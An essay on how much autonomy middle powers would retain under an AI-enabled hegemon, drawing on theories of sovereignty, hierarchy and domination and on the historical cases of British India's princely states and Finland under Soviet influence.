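# How much autonomy middle powers would retain under an AI-enabled hegemon

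## What autonomy means for a state under a dominant power

Middle powers, such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, have significant economic, military or diplomatic weight but cannot match the strongest states. Those states could do them great military or economic harm, yet middle powers set their own taxes, run their own courts and schools, and fairly often refuse their allies' requests. Their autonomy is the range of decisions they can make and carry out without another state's permission. Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of how secure that autonomy is, because the United States or China might gain a large enough lead in it to change what weaker states can refuse.

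In an early analysis, *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue that AI may widen the gap between middle powers and great powers just as many middle powers expect to gain influence. They also argue that a leading power trying to use AI to achieve dominance will still need resources and partners it does not control, and will have trouble adopting the technology at home. A wider gap in power therefore need not cause an equal loss of autonomy for other states. Estimating that loss requires knowing what autonomy a weaker state has to begin with.

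Scholars do not agree on how to define a middle power. Teo (2023), in *The Study of Middle Powers and Their Behaviour*, finds three main approaches, based on a state's material capabilities, its identity or its behaviour. Struye de Swielande, in *Middle powers*, counts four: function, capabilities, norms and behaviour. Capabilities matter most for autonomy, since a reputation for good diplomacy does little for a government that lacks the means to refuse a dominant power's demands. Capabilities also vary among middle powers. France has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, while Brazil has neither.

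A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main terms on which other states act. A client state is legally independent, but its government depends on a stronger patron and defers to it on some matters. In *Indirect Rule*, the political scientist David Lake describes how this commonly works. A group inside the client state adopts the policies that the dominant state prefers, and the dominant state supports that group in exchange. Such control can be hard to detect from outside because the client's rulers may never receive an order they would want to refuse. Lake finds indirect rule more likely where the dominant state has large specific assets at risk and where governing takes few resources. Any technology that reduces the resources needed for supervision would affect the second condition.

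### Four meanings of sovereignty

Most client states have flags, embassies and votes at the United Nations, so formal independence is a poor guide to autonomy. Stephen Krasner's *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001) explains why by separating four meanings of sovereignty.

A state has international legal sovereignty, or legal sovereignty for short, when other states recognize it as an independent equal, able to make treaties. It has Westphalian sovereignty when it excludes outside authority from its territory, in law and in fact. Domestic sovereignty concerns the authorities within a state and how effectively they can regulate what people do. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control the movement of goods, money, people, ideas and diseases across the border.

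The second name, "Westphalian", refers to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which had almost nothing to do with non-intervention. Two eighteenth-century legal theorists, Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff, made non-intervention an explicit principle. Krasner used "Westphalian" in *Sovereignty*, but the 2001 article replaces it with "Vattelian". "Westphalian" remains the common term.

Eastern Europe during the Cold War shows how a state can keep its legal sovereignty but lose its Westphalian sovereignty. Other governments recognised Czechoslovakia and signed treaties with it, while the Soviet Union intervened deeply in its domestic institutions. After Soviet-led forces ended the Prague Spring reforms in 1968, Czechoslovakia's policies followed from a constitutional structure and a leadership that outsiders had imposed. Somalia in the late 1990s was nearly the reverse case. It could not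 police its own borders, but according to Krasner its Westphalian sovereignty could survive as long as no outsider tried to shape its institutions. Krasner concludes that sovereignty is "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together".

States also give up parts of their sovereignty voluntarily. The members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to sign treaties that put a common court and a common monetary authority above their own. Krasner distinguishes four ways a state can compromise its sovereignty. In a convention, such as a human rights accord, a government binds itself whatever others do. In a contract, it gives something up on condition that the other parties keep their side. Coercion leaves the weaker state worse off, either through credible threats, which it may still defy, or through moves that undercut its bargaining position. Under imposition, the weaker state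 has no option but to comply. The boundary between coercion and imposition depends on how much harm a government could survive if it refused, so a shift in power can move a state from one to the other without any change to a treaty.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty to national AI policies. It classes as Westphalian the fear that relying on American or Chinese language models will let outsiders dictate local reality. Its example is GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, which described the ownership of Dokdo as disputed between Japan and South Korea. This contradicted the South Korean government's position and spurred Korean efforts to build national models. The worry is reasonable, but classing it as Westphalian stretches Krasner's definition, because a foreign model that gives unwelcome answers has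 influence in South Korea but no authority there. Westphalian sovereignty would be at stake if a supplier, or the government behind it, made access conditional on how South Korea ran its institutions.

### Hierarchy as a bargain

Krasner's scheme identifies which kind of sovereignty a state has lost, but it is less helpful for judging how much. In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) accepts the usual starting point of international relations theory, anarchy, which means that no government stands above states. He rejects the usual inference that no state therefore has authority over another, because the lack of a world government does not show that every pair of states deals as equals.

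Lake argues that authority between states grows out of an exchange. The dominant state provides order, which means protection against violence, reasonably secure property and an expectation that others will keep their promises. In return, the subordinate state complies with the demands that this order requires and accepts them as legitimate. Subordinates will withdraw that acceptance if the dominant state repeatedly fails to protect them, and a subordinate that disobeys may face punishment that its neighbours regard as rightful.

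This kind of authority is a matter of degree. Lake imagines a dominant state, A, with accepted authority over actions 1 to 5 of a subordinate state, B, which decides all its other actions for itself. If A's authority later covers actions 1 to 8, the hierarchy has grown. B might accept that A can forbid it from allying with a third state, yet deny that A can call it to war. The scale runs from the Westphalian ideal, in which A has no authority over B, to the opposite extreme, in which B has no right to decide anything for itself.

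Subordinate states receive benefits for the autonomy they give up. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, found that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than other states. They are also more open to trade, and the dominant state is more likely to aid them in a crisis. In return, they tend to follow it into wars, though they often contribute little beyond a declaration of war. Nearly all Latin American states, for example, followed the United States into both world wars.

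To compare countries, Lake built four indicators of American hierarchy for 1950 to 2000, two of which concern security. The first is the number of American military personnel in a country divided by its population. An attack launched from an American base draws the host into a war, and troops stationed there can restrain a host that might start one. The second indicator, independent alliances, is one divided by the number of a country's allies that are not also allies of the United States. Each country counts as its own ally, so the divisor never falls below one, and a country with no American alliance scores zero. A high score means that the country has few allies outside the American network.

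The economic pair begins with the exchange-rate regime, on a scale of four steps. A floating currency implies no hierarchy. Above it come a currency that crawls in step with the dollar, then a fixed dollar rate, and at the top a currency board or outright adoption of the dollar, at which point the country imports American monetary policy whole. Relative trade dependence, the other economic indicator, compares trade with the United States to trade with the other permanent members of the Security Council. For country *i* it is

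$$D_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{i,US}}{GDP_i} - \sum_{j}\frac{T_{i,j}}{GDP_i}\right)$$

where *T* is total trade and *j* runs over Britain, China, France and Russia. A country whose American trade equals 30 per cent of its output, and whose trade with those four together equals 10 per cent, would score 0.20. Lake rescales every indicator so that its highest value in 1995 equals one, then adds them in pairs to get one index for security and one for economics. In 1995 Panama was the most subordinate state on security. On economics it was Canada.

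The Canadian result shows what the indicators miss. Canada in 1995 was a rich democracy that wrote its own laws, and eight years later its government declined to join the American invasion of Iraq. Lake's figures measure how much leverage the United States had over a country, but they contain very little about whether Washington used it, or on which decisions. They also rest on a generous idea of consent. Lake treats a government's long failure to find other trading partners as tacit acceptance of American influence, but Canada trades with the United States largely because of where Canada is. Trade figures cannot distinguish a state that accepts a bargain from one that never had an alternative, and a theory of authority by agreement needs some way to do so.

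Lake's indicators also have more technical gaps. They count only formal alliances, so they miss the real ties between the United States and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel, a limitation acknowledged in the article. The trade formula omits Germany and Japan, so a country with large markets there can look more tied to America than it is. There are no comparable scores for China or the Soviet Union as dominant powers. No indicator covers satellite intelligence, computer chips, software or frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A country could host no foreign soldiers, float its currency and spread its trade widely, yet still depend on a single foreign supplier for the AI that runs its tax office.

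### From independence to empire

Another drawback of Lake's count is that it treats all actions alike. Authority over a country's alliances and authority over its press law would each add one to the tally, though few governments would regard the two losses as equal. Adam Watson, a diplomat turned historian of state systems, distinguished between them in *The Evolution of International Society* (1992).

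Watson placed relations between communities on a spectrum from absolute independence to absolute empire, neither of which occurs in practice. Independent states keep the final say over external as well as domestic decisions, although alliances and mutual dependence always narrow their choices. Under hegemony, one power or a small group of powers can "lay down the law" about relations between states but leaves those states domestically independent. Under dominion, an imperial authority partly determines the internal government of other communities, but they remain separate states with some control over their own affairs. Examples include Herod's kingdom under Augustus, the Indian princely states under the British, and the countries of Soviet eastern Europe until shortly before Watson wrote. Under empire, the centre administers other communities directly.

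Many writers place suzerainty between hegemony and dominion. Watson found the term troublesome and discusses it as a vaguer concept alongside the four main categories. In international law it usually means that one state exercises political control over another, but in many historical settings it meant a shadowy overlordship with little substance. The term also raises the question of acceptance, since some scholars used "suzerain system" for one whose members agreed that someone should be in charge.

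Watson compared these categories to the colours of a rainbow, which are convenient divisions of a continuous spectrum. Relations shift along the spectrum over time, and two neighbours of the same great power may be at different points on it. He also asked whether systems behave like a pendulum, pulled back from either extreme towards a midpoint between hegemony and dominion. Part of the pull would come from the weaker states. All the hegemonies he studied involved continual dialogue, and none could work without at least the acquiescence of the states beneath it.

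For middle powers, the range between hegemony and dominion matters most. Japan or Britain could lose much of its freedom in foreign policy and remain recognisably self-governing. That would no longer be true if a foreign power intervened in its courts, budget or broadcasting, even in only a few decisions a year.

### The master who does not interfere

Lake and Watson both describe authority that a dominant power exercises, or could exercise with some acceptance. Neither settles how autonomous states are when a dominant power could intervene anywhere but chooses not to. Political philosophers have debated the same question about individuals, usually using the example of a slave whose master chooses not to interfere.

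In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) argues that a slave whose kindly owner never gives an order is still unfree. A person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has a power of arbitrary interference in it, meaning the power to interfere on purpose without that person's permission or control. Pettit calls exposure to such a power domination. Besides force, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it and bluffing. In the extreme case, the dominating party can do these things without consequences or opposition. The philosopher Niko Kolodny challenged the weight that republicans give to this kind of freedom. In reply, Pettit (2026) restates in *Domination and Subordination* that the Roman slave lacked freedom however much latitude the master allowed.

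Pettit extends the argument to whole peoples. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects from one another well enough that each could look a neighbour in the eye without fear. But their good treatment would depend on the rulers' good will, since nothing would force the rulers to continue it. Pettit's ideal is a world of free peoples whom no other state, international agency or multinational company dominates. In *The Domination of States*, Dorothea Gädeke (2016) objects that this ideal allows only representative states to demand that outsiders not dominate them. Gädeke argues that dominating any state, representative or not, means dominating its people in their basic power to constitute themselves politically.

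Defenders of the older, "negative" idea of liberty hold that freedom is the absence of interference. In its simplest form, this view implies that a government nobody obstructs has lost no freedom. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, agrees that only actual interference counts, but defines interference broadly. On this definition, prison walls interfere with a prisoner who sits still in the middle of the cell, and a law against painting houses white interferes with every owner, including those who never buy paint. A slave with a gentle owner likewise suffers interference all the time, simply by being a slave. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer concede that the gentle owner may not be interfering, but argue that the slave is unfree because interference would follow if the slave were less obliging. How unfree the slave is then depends on how likely that interference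 is.

These positions lead to different conclusions about states. Suppose a hegemon could shut down a middle power's payment system overnight, but for forty years it neither does so nor hints that it might. On the plain negative view, the middle power has lost nothing. For Carter and Kramer, the answer would depend on how probable a shutdown was, and whether it became more probable when the weaker government defied the hegemon. For Goldwater, it would depend on whether there was a standing prohibition, perhaps one that nobody had needed to state. Pettit would say that the hegemon dominated the middle power for all forty years.

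Pettit's view has a difficulty that is more serious for states than for people. If exposure to possible interference is enough to make a state unfree, then every middle power is unfree already, because a nuclear power could destroy it and a coalition of its neighbours could probably overrun it. An AI-enabled hegemon would then change little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) describes the republican replies but leaves the dispute open. One reply is that only interference with impunity counts. Another is that a group of potential attackers dominates only if its members know one another's intentions and have an obvious plan for acting together. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett offer a third, that a possible threat can be set aside if publicly knowing that it would never materialise would make no significant practical difference.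 Critics answer that a threat people can safely disregard is just an improbable one, which returns the argument to Carter and Kramer's position.

Ingham and Lovett's test is useful for studying states, whatever its philosophical merits. If a credible promise from Washington or Beijing never to use a particular power would change how a middle power's banks, investors and ministers behaved, that power was already shaping their decisions. Pettit's definition also allows for degrees of domination, so a hegemon that would face serious consequences for interfering dominates less than one that could interfere without any. Whether a hegemon's good intentions could ever end its domination is a separate question.

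### Five measures of control

A fair account of a weaker state's position must therefore record both what the dominant power does and what it could do. Five measures do this, and each draws on the theories above.

Scope is the set of policy areas that the dominant power controls, such as defence, trade or domestic law. This is close to Lake's count of actions, but adds Watson's distinction between external and internal affairs. Granularity is how finely the dominant power can single out and act on particular decisions, firms or people. It gets little attention in the theories, though it greatly affects daily life under a hegemon. A tariff on all of a country's steel is coarse, while a veto on one company's contract or one official's promotion is fine-grained. A state could face such vetoes even in an area where it formally kept full control.

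Cost is what the dominant power must spend or risk to monitor the weaker state and enforce compliance, and it distinguishes ordinary great-power pressure from Pettit's limiting case. Durability is how long the dominance lasts and how hard it is to reverse. Recourse is the weaker state's ability to resist, retaliate, appeal, or turn to another power. Lake's independent alliances capture one form of recourse, and Krasner's imposition describes the case where the weaker state has none.

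A state can keep its autonomy on one measure and lose it on another. A protectorate may have no foreign policy of its own for a century and still run its villages without interference. Another state might keep an embassy in every capital while a patron quietly vets its ministers. Retaliation is only one of the things that can make interference difficult for a hegemon, so a government with no means of reply may still be safe if watching it would take more officials than the hegemon can spare.

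### Three strengths of AI-enabled hegemon

An AI-enabled hegemon is a state whose dominance rests mainly on a lead in AI and the military, economic and surveillance advantages it brings. The term can cover very different amounts of power, and much of the disagreement about what would happen to middle powers comes from people picturing different amounts. It helps to distinguish three levels of dominance.

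In the weakest form of AI-enabled hegemony, the hegemon controls a chokepoint, a supply or service that others need and few can provide, and uses it to decide who gets frontier AI systems, how soon and on what terms. The balance of military and economic power stays roughly the same. A state cut off from the best systems could look for another supplier or use open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. The harm would depend on how far those substitutes lagged behind.

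A stronger hegemon far exceeds other states in military power and economic output because AI has improved its weapons and greatly enlarged its economy. Losing access to its market or its protection would hurt other states more than losing access to its AI models. They could still harm it. Some would have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, and some would control materials or machinery that it needed. Ahmed and Chorev expect dependence on outsiders to hold back leading powers, and that dependence would still give the outsiders some bargaining power.

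The strongest kind of hegemon has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could overcome all its rivals together. Whether and how such a lead could arise is disputed. If it did, a middle power could no longer find safety in an alliance, because the alliance would lose too. The hegemon could use what Krasner calls imposition against any state on any subject, and whatever autonomy remained would last only as long as the hegemon allowed it, much as in Pettit's benevolent colony.

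Either the United States or China could occupy any of these positions, but they would start with different sources of influence. An American hegemon would add AI to a network of bases, alliances and dollar ties that already includes many middle powers, and some of them might notice little change at first. China has far fewer formal allies and foreign bases, so its early leverage would more likely come from trade and technology. Japan and South Korea, which host American troops and trade heavily with China, would feel pressure from both sides.

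## The princely states of British India: close supervision through resident officials

From 1818 to 1947 Britain supervised several hundred Indian kingdoms that it never formally absorbed. Hereditary princes governed these "princely states", while British officials administered the rest of the country, called British India. Watson classified the states as being under dominion, although lawyers of the time usually spoke of British suzerainty.

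Counts of the states vary because nobody settled what qualified as a state. According to the encyclopedia entry *Princely States*, the *Imperial Gazetteer* of 1909 listed 693, including Nepal and the Shan states of Burma, while the official Indian States Committee counted 562 in 1929. *British Policy Towards the Indian States* (Ashton, 1977) reproduces the committee's figures. The states covered about 598,000 square miles and held 68.7 million people, roughly two-fifths of the subcontinent's land and two-ninths of its population. Most were tiny, with only 28 having more than half a million people and the smallest having 184. Hyderabad, the largest, was about as big as England and Scotland together and had over 14 million people.

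### What the princes gave up and what they kept

Paramountcy was the name for Britain's supremacy over the states. The East India Company, the trading company that ruled British India until 1858, at first stayed out of most kingdoms' internal affairs because it was too weak to interfere. After winning several battles in central India in 1817–18, it required the states to accept it as the "paramount power". According to Iyer (2010), *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, a ruler usually could not declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without British permission, and many treaties also capped the size of the ruler's army. Most states owed Britain an annual tribute. Across the states Iyer studied, it ranged from nothing to 28 per cent of revenue.

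The princes kept their own taxes, police and law codes, and some kept their own currency. Their judicial powers depended on their state's rank. A "first-class" state could sentence its own subjects to death, but not British subjects, while a "third-class" state could try only civil cases over small sums. This autonomy belonged largely to the ruler. Ashton writes that in most states the prince could change the law by decree and dismiss judges at will, and nobody could appeal against him to a higher court.

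A princely state was most vulnerable when its ruler died without a natural heir. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, refused to recognise adopted heirs and annexed four such states. The Company's directors in London disallowed another of his annexations, and his successor reversed one more. When the great rebellion of 1857 began among the Company's Indian soldiers, many princes sent troops and supplies to the British. When the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, it gave up further annexation and promised to recognise adopted heirs, but kept the right to intervene against serious misrule.

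The treaties were a poor guide to what Britain could demand. British officials maintained that paramountcy grew with circumstances and that no document could define it. Ashton explains that when a dispute with one state led them to write down a new principle, they often applied it to all the others. They extended their control over railways, canals, customs, currency, salt and opium this way in the later nineteenth century. Sir William Lee-Warner, a leading authority on the subject, wrote that the full extent of British interference in the states' internal departments "never can be defined". This was close to what Pettit means by domination, since Britain itself decided how far it was entitled to interfere.

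### How a Resident worked

The Company supervised a state through a Resident, a British official who lived at the ruler's capital. *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (Fisher, 1984) describes how a single Resident came to control a kingdom through "advice" to its prince. Britain later copied the system in Malaya and in East and West Africa because it avoided the expense and political trouble of annexation.

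The arrangement often began with a "subsidiary alliance", such as the one Hyderabad made in 1798, in which a ruler accepted a Company force on his territory and paid for it in cash or land. The force protected him from his neighbours and from rebels at home, but it also gave military backing to whatever the Resident advised.

The prince could not conduct his own diplomacy. The Resident handled the state's dealings with the outside world, and the prince's letters to other courts went through the Residency or needed its approval. The Resident also reported to the governor-general on the ruler's finances, health, ministers and quarrels. For this he relied on a munshi, an Indian secretary who drafted letters in Persian, interpreted at audiences and knew whom to ask at court.

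The resident used what he had learned to advise the prince, above all on who should be the dewan, or chief minister. *The Power Behind the Throne* (Keen, 2003) notes that treaties often bound princes to rule according to British advice. A prince who kept refusing it might have to share power with a British administrator, or lose his throne to a relative. Of the 71 states in one of Iyer's samples, 21 had a ruler deposed between 1858 and 1947. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, forced fifteen rulers to abdicate or temporarily give up their powers.

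The British controlled a state most closely when its ruler died and left a child as heir. Officials could then run the state through a regency, choose the boy's English tutor or send him to a college for princes, and reorganise the administration before he came of age. Keen finds that the British were involved in virtually every part of palace life, including disputed successions, schooling, marriages and court ceremony.

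Not every Resident had this much power. In the early nineteenth century the Residents with Sindhia, the ruler of Gwalior, and with the Raja of Berar were little more than ambassadors, while the Resident at Delhi effectively governed in place of the Mughal emperor.

### Baroda, 1875

Baroda, in western India, was one of five states whose rulers received the highest ceremonial salute, 21 guns. Malhar Rao became its Gaekwad, or ruler, in 1870. The Resident, Colonel Robert Phayre, repeatedly reported extortion and cruelty, and a British commission of inquiry upheld many of the complaints. In July 1874 the viceroy, Lord Northbrook, gave Malhar Rao until the end of 1875 to reform.

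By then the Resident and the ruler were open enemies. In early November 1874 Malhar Rao asked Northbrook to recall Phayre, and a week later Phayre reported that someone had put arsenic in his drink. Northbrook replaced Phayre, but in January 1875 he also had Malhar Rao arrested. A commission of three British and three Indian members, including the rulers of Gwalior and Jaipur, heard the poisoning charge. The British members found Malhar Rao guilty, but the Indian members did not.

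The government deposed him in April anyway. It cited misconduct and misgovernment instead of the poisoning, although the deadline for reform was still eight months away. Britain could therefore remove the ruler of a state of about two million people without going to war or winning the case it had brought against him.

Britain did not annex Baroda. With British approval, the widow of the previous Gaekwad adopted a twelve-year-old boy from another branch of the family, who became Sayajirao III. An experienced Indian administrator, T. Madhava Rao, took over as dewan. Sayajirao reigned until 1939 and did not always defer to the British, even though they had approved his selection. At the Delhi Durbar of 1911 he scandalised British officials with a perfunctory bow to George V. His government introduced compulsory primary education in 1892, Iyer notes, while the neighbouring Central Provinces,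 under direct British rule, did not do so until 1920.

### Hyderabad and the letter of 1926

Hyderabad had far more people and money than Baroda, and its ruler, the Nizam, tried a legal argument in a dispute over Berar, a cotton-growing province. In 1853, after the Nizam fell behind on payments for soldiers under British officers, Dalhousie made him assign Berar to the Company so its revenue would pay for them. The province legally remained the Nizam's. In 1902 Curzon replaced the assignment with a perpetual lease at 2.5 million rupees a year.

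In 1923, Osman Ali Khan, a later Nizam who had given Britain large sums during the First World War, asked for Berar back. When Britain refused, he argued that Hyderabad had surrendered control only over foreign affairs, and that it was as independent in its internal affairs as the British government was in British India. He wanted a commission to examine the claim.

Lord Reading, the viceroy, replied in March 1926 that British sovereignty in India was supreme and did not rest on treaties alone, so no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with Britain as an equal. He also refused the commission. The Nizam lost the province, and although he had treated his treaties as agreements that bound both parties, Reading reserved the final say on their meaning for Britain.

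Reading's letter alarmed other princes, who pressed for a definition of Britain's powers. The Indian States Committee concluded in 1929 that "paramountcy must remain paramount". Yet the Nizam went on taxing and judging his subjects much as before. In 1936 Britain acknowledged his sovereignty over Berar and let his heir take the title Prince of Berar, but British officials continued to run the province, so in Krasner's terms the Nizam held legal title there without authority.

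### Few officers and unreliable information

Britain supervised the princely states with a very small staff. Fisher compiled biographies of 615 officials, virtually everyone who held a political post in the states from the 1760s to 1857. According to Ashton, the department responsible had about 180 officers in the early twentieth century, and they also handled foreign and frontier affairs. Even if all of them had worked on the states, there would have been only one for every 380,000 inhabitants. Provincial governments looked after many of the smaller states, so there were in fact somewhat more officials per inhabitant. A minister told Parliament that by January 1939 the political service had only 104 regular posts, 92 of them held by Europeans (Hansard, 1939).

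The system also cost Britain little because the states paid for much of it. Iyer's figures for the 1890s show that they raised 3.42 rupees per head in revenue and kept 3.20 after tribute. The tribute gave Britain about 6 per cent of their revenue, plus any land they had ceded to pay for troops.

A small staff had to depend on other people's knowledge. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* (Wilkinson 2019) studies Residents and their munshis between 1798 and 1818. A Resident needed a munshi's contacts and command of court manners, but the more he delegated, the harder it was to appear in charge. His superiors worried about what munshis did in his name, and dismissed some for corruption. They could not fully trust the Resident either. Wilkinson's *Empire of Influence* describes Residents who misrepresented their activities to protect their authority, while headquarters in Calcutta often left their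 letters unanswered.

Some Residents also grew close to the courts they were supposed to watch. James Achilles Kirkpatrick, Resident at Hyderabad from 1798 to 1805, married a young noblewoman from a prominent local family, and the governor-general had him investigated. Keen finds that able dewans and their bureaucracies increasingly outmanoeuvred later Residents, and that princes set up parallel administrations of palace favourites to get round the official one. Keen argues that government in the states could not have functioned without constant negotiation between British officers and Indian rulers and politicians. The shortage of trustworthy observers protected the princes in a way that no treaty did, and this protection is the one most at risk if AI systems can do a Resident's work.

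In the early twentieth century the British also came to see the princes as allies against Indian nationalism, and so limited intervention to cases of gross misgovernment. Ashton judges that the policy failed by its own aims, because administration in the states deteriorated rapidly and made them easy targets for nationalist attack. The British began to reverse course only shortly before the Second World War. The princes had gained autonomy because Britain needed their support, but they had acquired no right to that autonomy.

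### Did domestic autonomy make a difference?

If Residents had made all the important decisions, a prince's subjects should have fared much like their neighbours in British India. Iyer tested this with data on Indian districts, mostly from 1961 to 1993. Districts the British had ruled directly had higher farm yields, but the British had tended to annex places with more rain and less barren land, so better land may explain the difference.

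Dalhousie's refusal to recognise adopted heirs made it possible to avoid the problem. Whether a ruler died without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856 was largely chance, and such a death should have had little effect on schools a century later except by bringing the state under British rule. Among areas that Britain had not annexed by 1847, Iyer used these deaths as an instrumental variable, a source of near-random variation in who came under direct rule. Such a death made annexation about 67 percentage points more likely. In the resulting estimates, the directly ruled areas no longer had a farming advantage, and they did worse on several measures of public services and welfare.

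| Outcome | Average | Iyer's estimate of the effect of direct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Villages with a middle school, 1981 and 1991 | 24.9% | 9.1 points lower |
| Villages with a small public clinic, 1981 and 1991 | 7.5% | 5.3 points lower |
| Villages with a road, 1981 and 1991 | 43.4% | 19.8 points lower |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, 1991 | 80.0 | 26.9 higher |
| People below the poverty line, 1993 | 31.5% | 12.3 points higher |

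As a check, Iyer looked at rulers who died without natural heirs between 1858 and 1884, when Britain no longer annexed states for that reason. Those deaths had no significant effect on public services overall. The gap also existed under British rule. In the 1911 census, when only about 5 per cent of people could read and write, literacy was roughly 3 percentage points lower in the directly ruled areas.

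The direction of these large effects is more certain than their size. Only eight states had a ruler die without an heir under Dalhousie, and Britain kept four of them. When Iyer compared districts only within the same modern Indian state, the overall difference in public services associated with such a death fell from 5.1 points to 1.3.

The cause of the difference is also uncertain. The princely states taxed more heavily, but this did not explain it. Iyer's preferred explanation is that princes had better incentives than British administrators because they expected to stay for decades and could lose their thrones for governing badly. States where Britain had deposed a ruler did no better than the directly ruled areas. If Iyer is right, British supervision may have improved princely government, which would fit Ashton's account of how that government declined once the British stopped interfering.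 But every prince faced the threat of deposition, so the data cannot separate its effect from that of long reigns. The data also include no Indian region entirely outside British control. They do suggest that princes had enough control over schools, clinics and roads for their choices to matter.

Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, extended the data and report that the gaps in services had closed by 2001, which they credit to Indian government programmes. That date is probably too early. Their estimated gap for middle schools was still 8 points in 2001, almost the same as in 1991, and it lost statistical significance because the estimate had become less precise. By 2011 it was close to zero. On other outcomes, Kundu and Vats (2021) find investment 8 to 10 per cent lower in directly ruled areas, but some of the research that Iyer and Weir review finds more private investment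 there, as well as less inequality between castes.

### The end of the princely states

Paramountcy ended on 15 August 1947, when Britain left India. The British did not transfer it to the new governments of India and Pakistan, so the princes were formally free of any overlord. But they were in no position to use that freedom, because most had small armies, few had any experience of diplomacy, and Britain no longer guaranteed their thrones.

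Nearly all had signed instruments of accession by that date. These gave the new governments control of defence, foreign affairs and communications, and left the princes most of their internal powers. The Nizam of Hyderabad held out for independence, but the Indian army invaded in September 1948 and his forces surrendered within five days. By 1950 India had merged all the states within its borders into its ordinary administration, in some cases after threatening force. The princes had kept their domestic autonomy through more than a century of British supervision, and they lost it within three years of the British leaving. India compensated them with annual payments known as privy purses, which it abolished in 1971.

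## Finland and the Warsaw Pact under Soviet dominance

From the end of the Second World War until 1989, the Soviet Union dominated most of the countries along its western border. Other governments recognised these countries as independent, unlike the Indian princely states, but Moscow left them very different amounts of autonomy. Finland held free elections and kept a market economy. East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had Communist governments and belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the alliance Moscow set up in 1955. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and led an invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, yet Romania pursued its own foreign policy for more than twenty years. Soviet strength alone cannot explain these differences, because none of these countries could have defeated the Soviet army.

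### Finland's treaty with Moscow

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, the second time alongside Germany. It lost about a tenth of its territory but escaped occupation. Under the peace terms it paid heavy reparations, leased Moscow a naval base ten miles from Helsinki, and agreed to ban organisations that spread anti-Soviet propaganda.

In early 1948 Stalin proposed a defence treaty to Finland like those he had just concluded with Hungary and Romania. Finland's president, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, thought Finland had to respect Soviet security interests but should concede as little as possible beyond them. According to Country Studies, a series of handbooks written for the American government, Paasikivi obtained significant changes to the treaty by making clear that Moscow would have to use force to get everything it wanted.

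The treaty, signed in April 1948, obliged Finland to fight if Germany or a German ally attacked it, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. The two governments would confer if there was a threat of such an attack. Finland had no duty to fight anywhere else, and the preamble mentioned Finland's wish to stay out of conflicts between the great powers. Later Finnish governments based their claim to neutrality on that phrase.

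Finland had already turned down American reconstruction aid under the Marshall Plan. Ekedahl (1972) writes in *"Finlandization" in Action*, a study for the CIA, that Moscow had warned it would regard acceptance as a hostile act. Ekedahl dates the refusal to 1948, but the Paris conference that Finland declined to attend met in July 1947. The refusal cost Finland hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Finnish diplomat Max Jakobson later defended Finland's refusal of American aid by pointing to Czechoslovakia, which accepted the American invitation, withdrew under Soviet pressure, and fell to a Communist coup within months. Ekedahl was not persuaded, because Finnish Communists prepared a coup in early 1948 even though Finland had refused the aid. Ekedahl thought the two countries fared differently because Finland's Communists were weaker and their opponents stronger.

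### How Finland learned to anticipate Moscow

Finns chose their parliament freely, but after 1958 they accepted that Moscow could keep a party out of the government. In August 1958 the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a coalition with 137 of the 200 seats in parliament. Moscow distrusted the Social Democrats, who had firmly supported the war against the Soviet Union. It withdrew its ambassador, delayed trade agreements and stopped deliveries of crude oil. Trade between the two countries fell by 20 per cent and did not return to its 1957 level until 1962. Fagerholm resigned before the end of 1958.

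It is unclear whether Urho Kekkonen had to give in to Soviet pressure over Fagerholm's coalition. The historians Holmila and Ahonen point out in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that his predecessor, Paasikivi, had kept a Social Democratic government in office around 1950 despite constant Soviet criticism. Kekkonen disliked Fagerholm's coalition himself and quickly gave in.

Kekkonen faced re-election in early 1962, and several parties united behind a rival, Olavi Honka. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet government sent a note proposing military consultations under the 1948 treaty, citing a threat from West Germany. Accepting would have ruined Finland's claim to neutrality, but refusing risked a confrontation. Kekkonen left the note unanswered and sent his foreign minister to Moscow, where the Soviet foreign minister complained about the parties backing Honka. In November Kekkonen met the Soviet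 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Novosibirsk. Honka withdrew during the meeting, and Khrushchev agreed to postpone the consultations. Historians still argue over whether Moscow was serious about holding consultations or had sent the note at Kekkonen's request.

After these two crises Moscow seldom had to apply as much pressure. When Finnish voters swung to the right in 1970, Moscow let the parties know that it would dislike any change in the coalition, and the new government had the same parties as the old one. Ekedahl stresses that Moscow could block a party or a politician but could rarely choose who governed instead. It had little influence over domestic legislation or over appointments below the top level, and Finns kept Communists away from the police and the armed forces.

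The press restrained itself in a similar way. Finland had no official censor for criticism of the Soviet Union. Editors decided what to leave out, with frequent suggestions from Finnish officials and occasional reminders from Soviet ones. Esko Salminen's history of the Finnish press, *The Silent Estate?*, also finds that Finns imposed these limits themselves. The limits grew stricter over time. In 1963 a leading Helsinki publisher brought out Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel about a Soviet labour camp, but in the 1970s it declined to publish his *Gulag Archipelago*.

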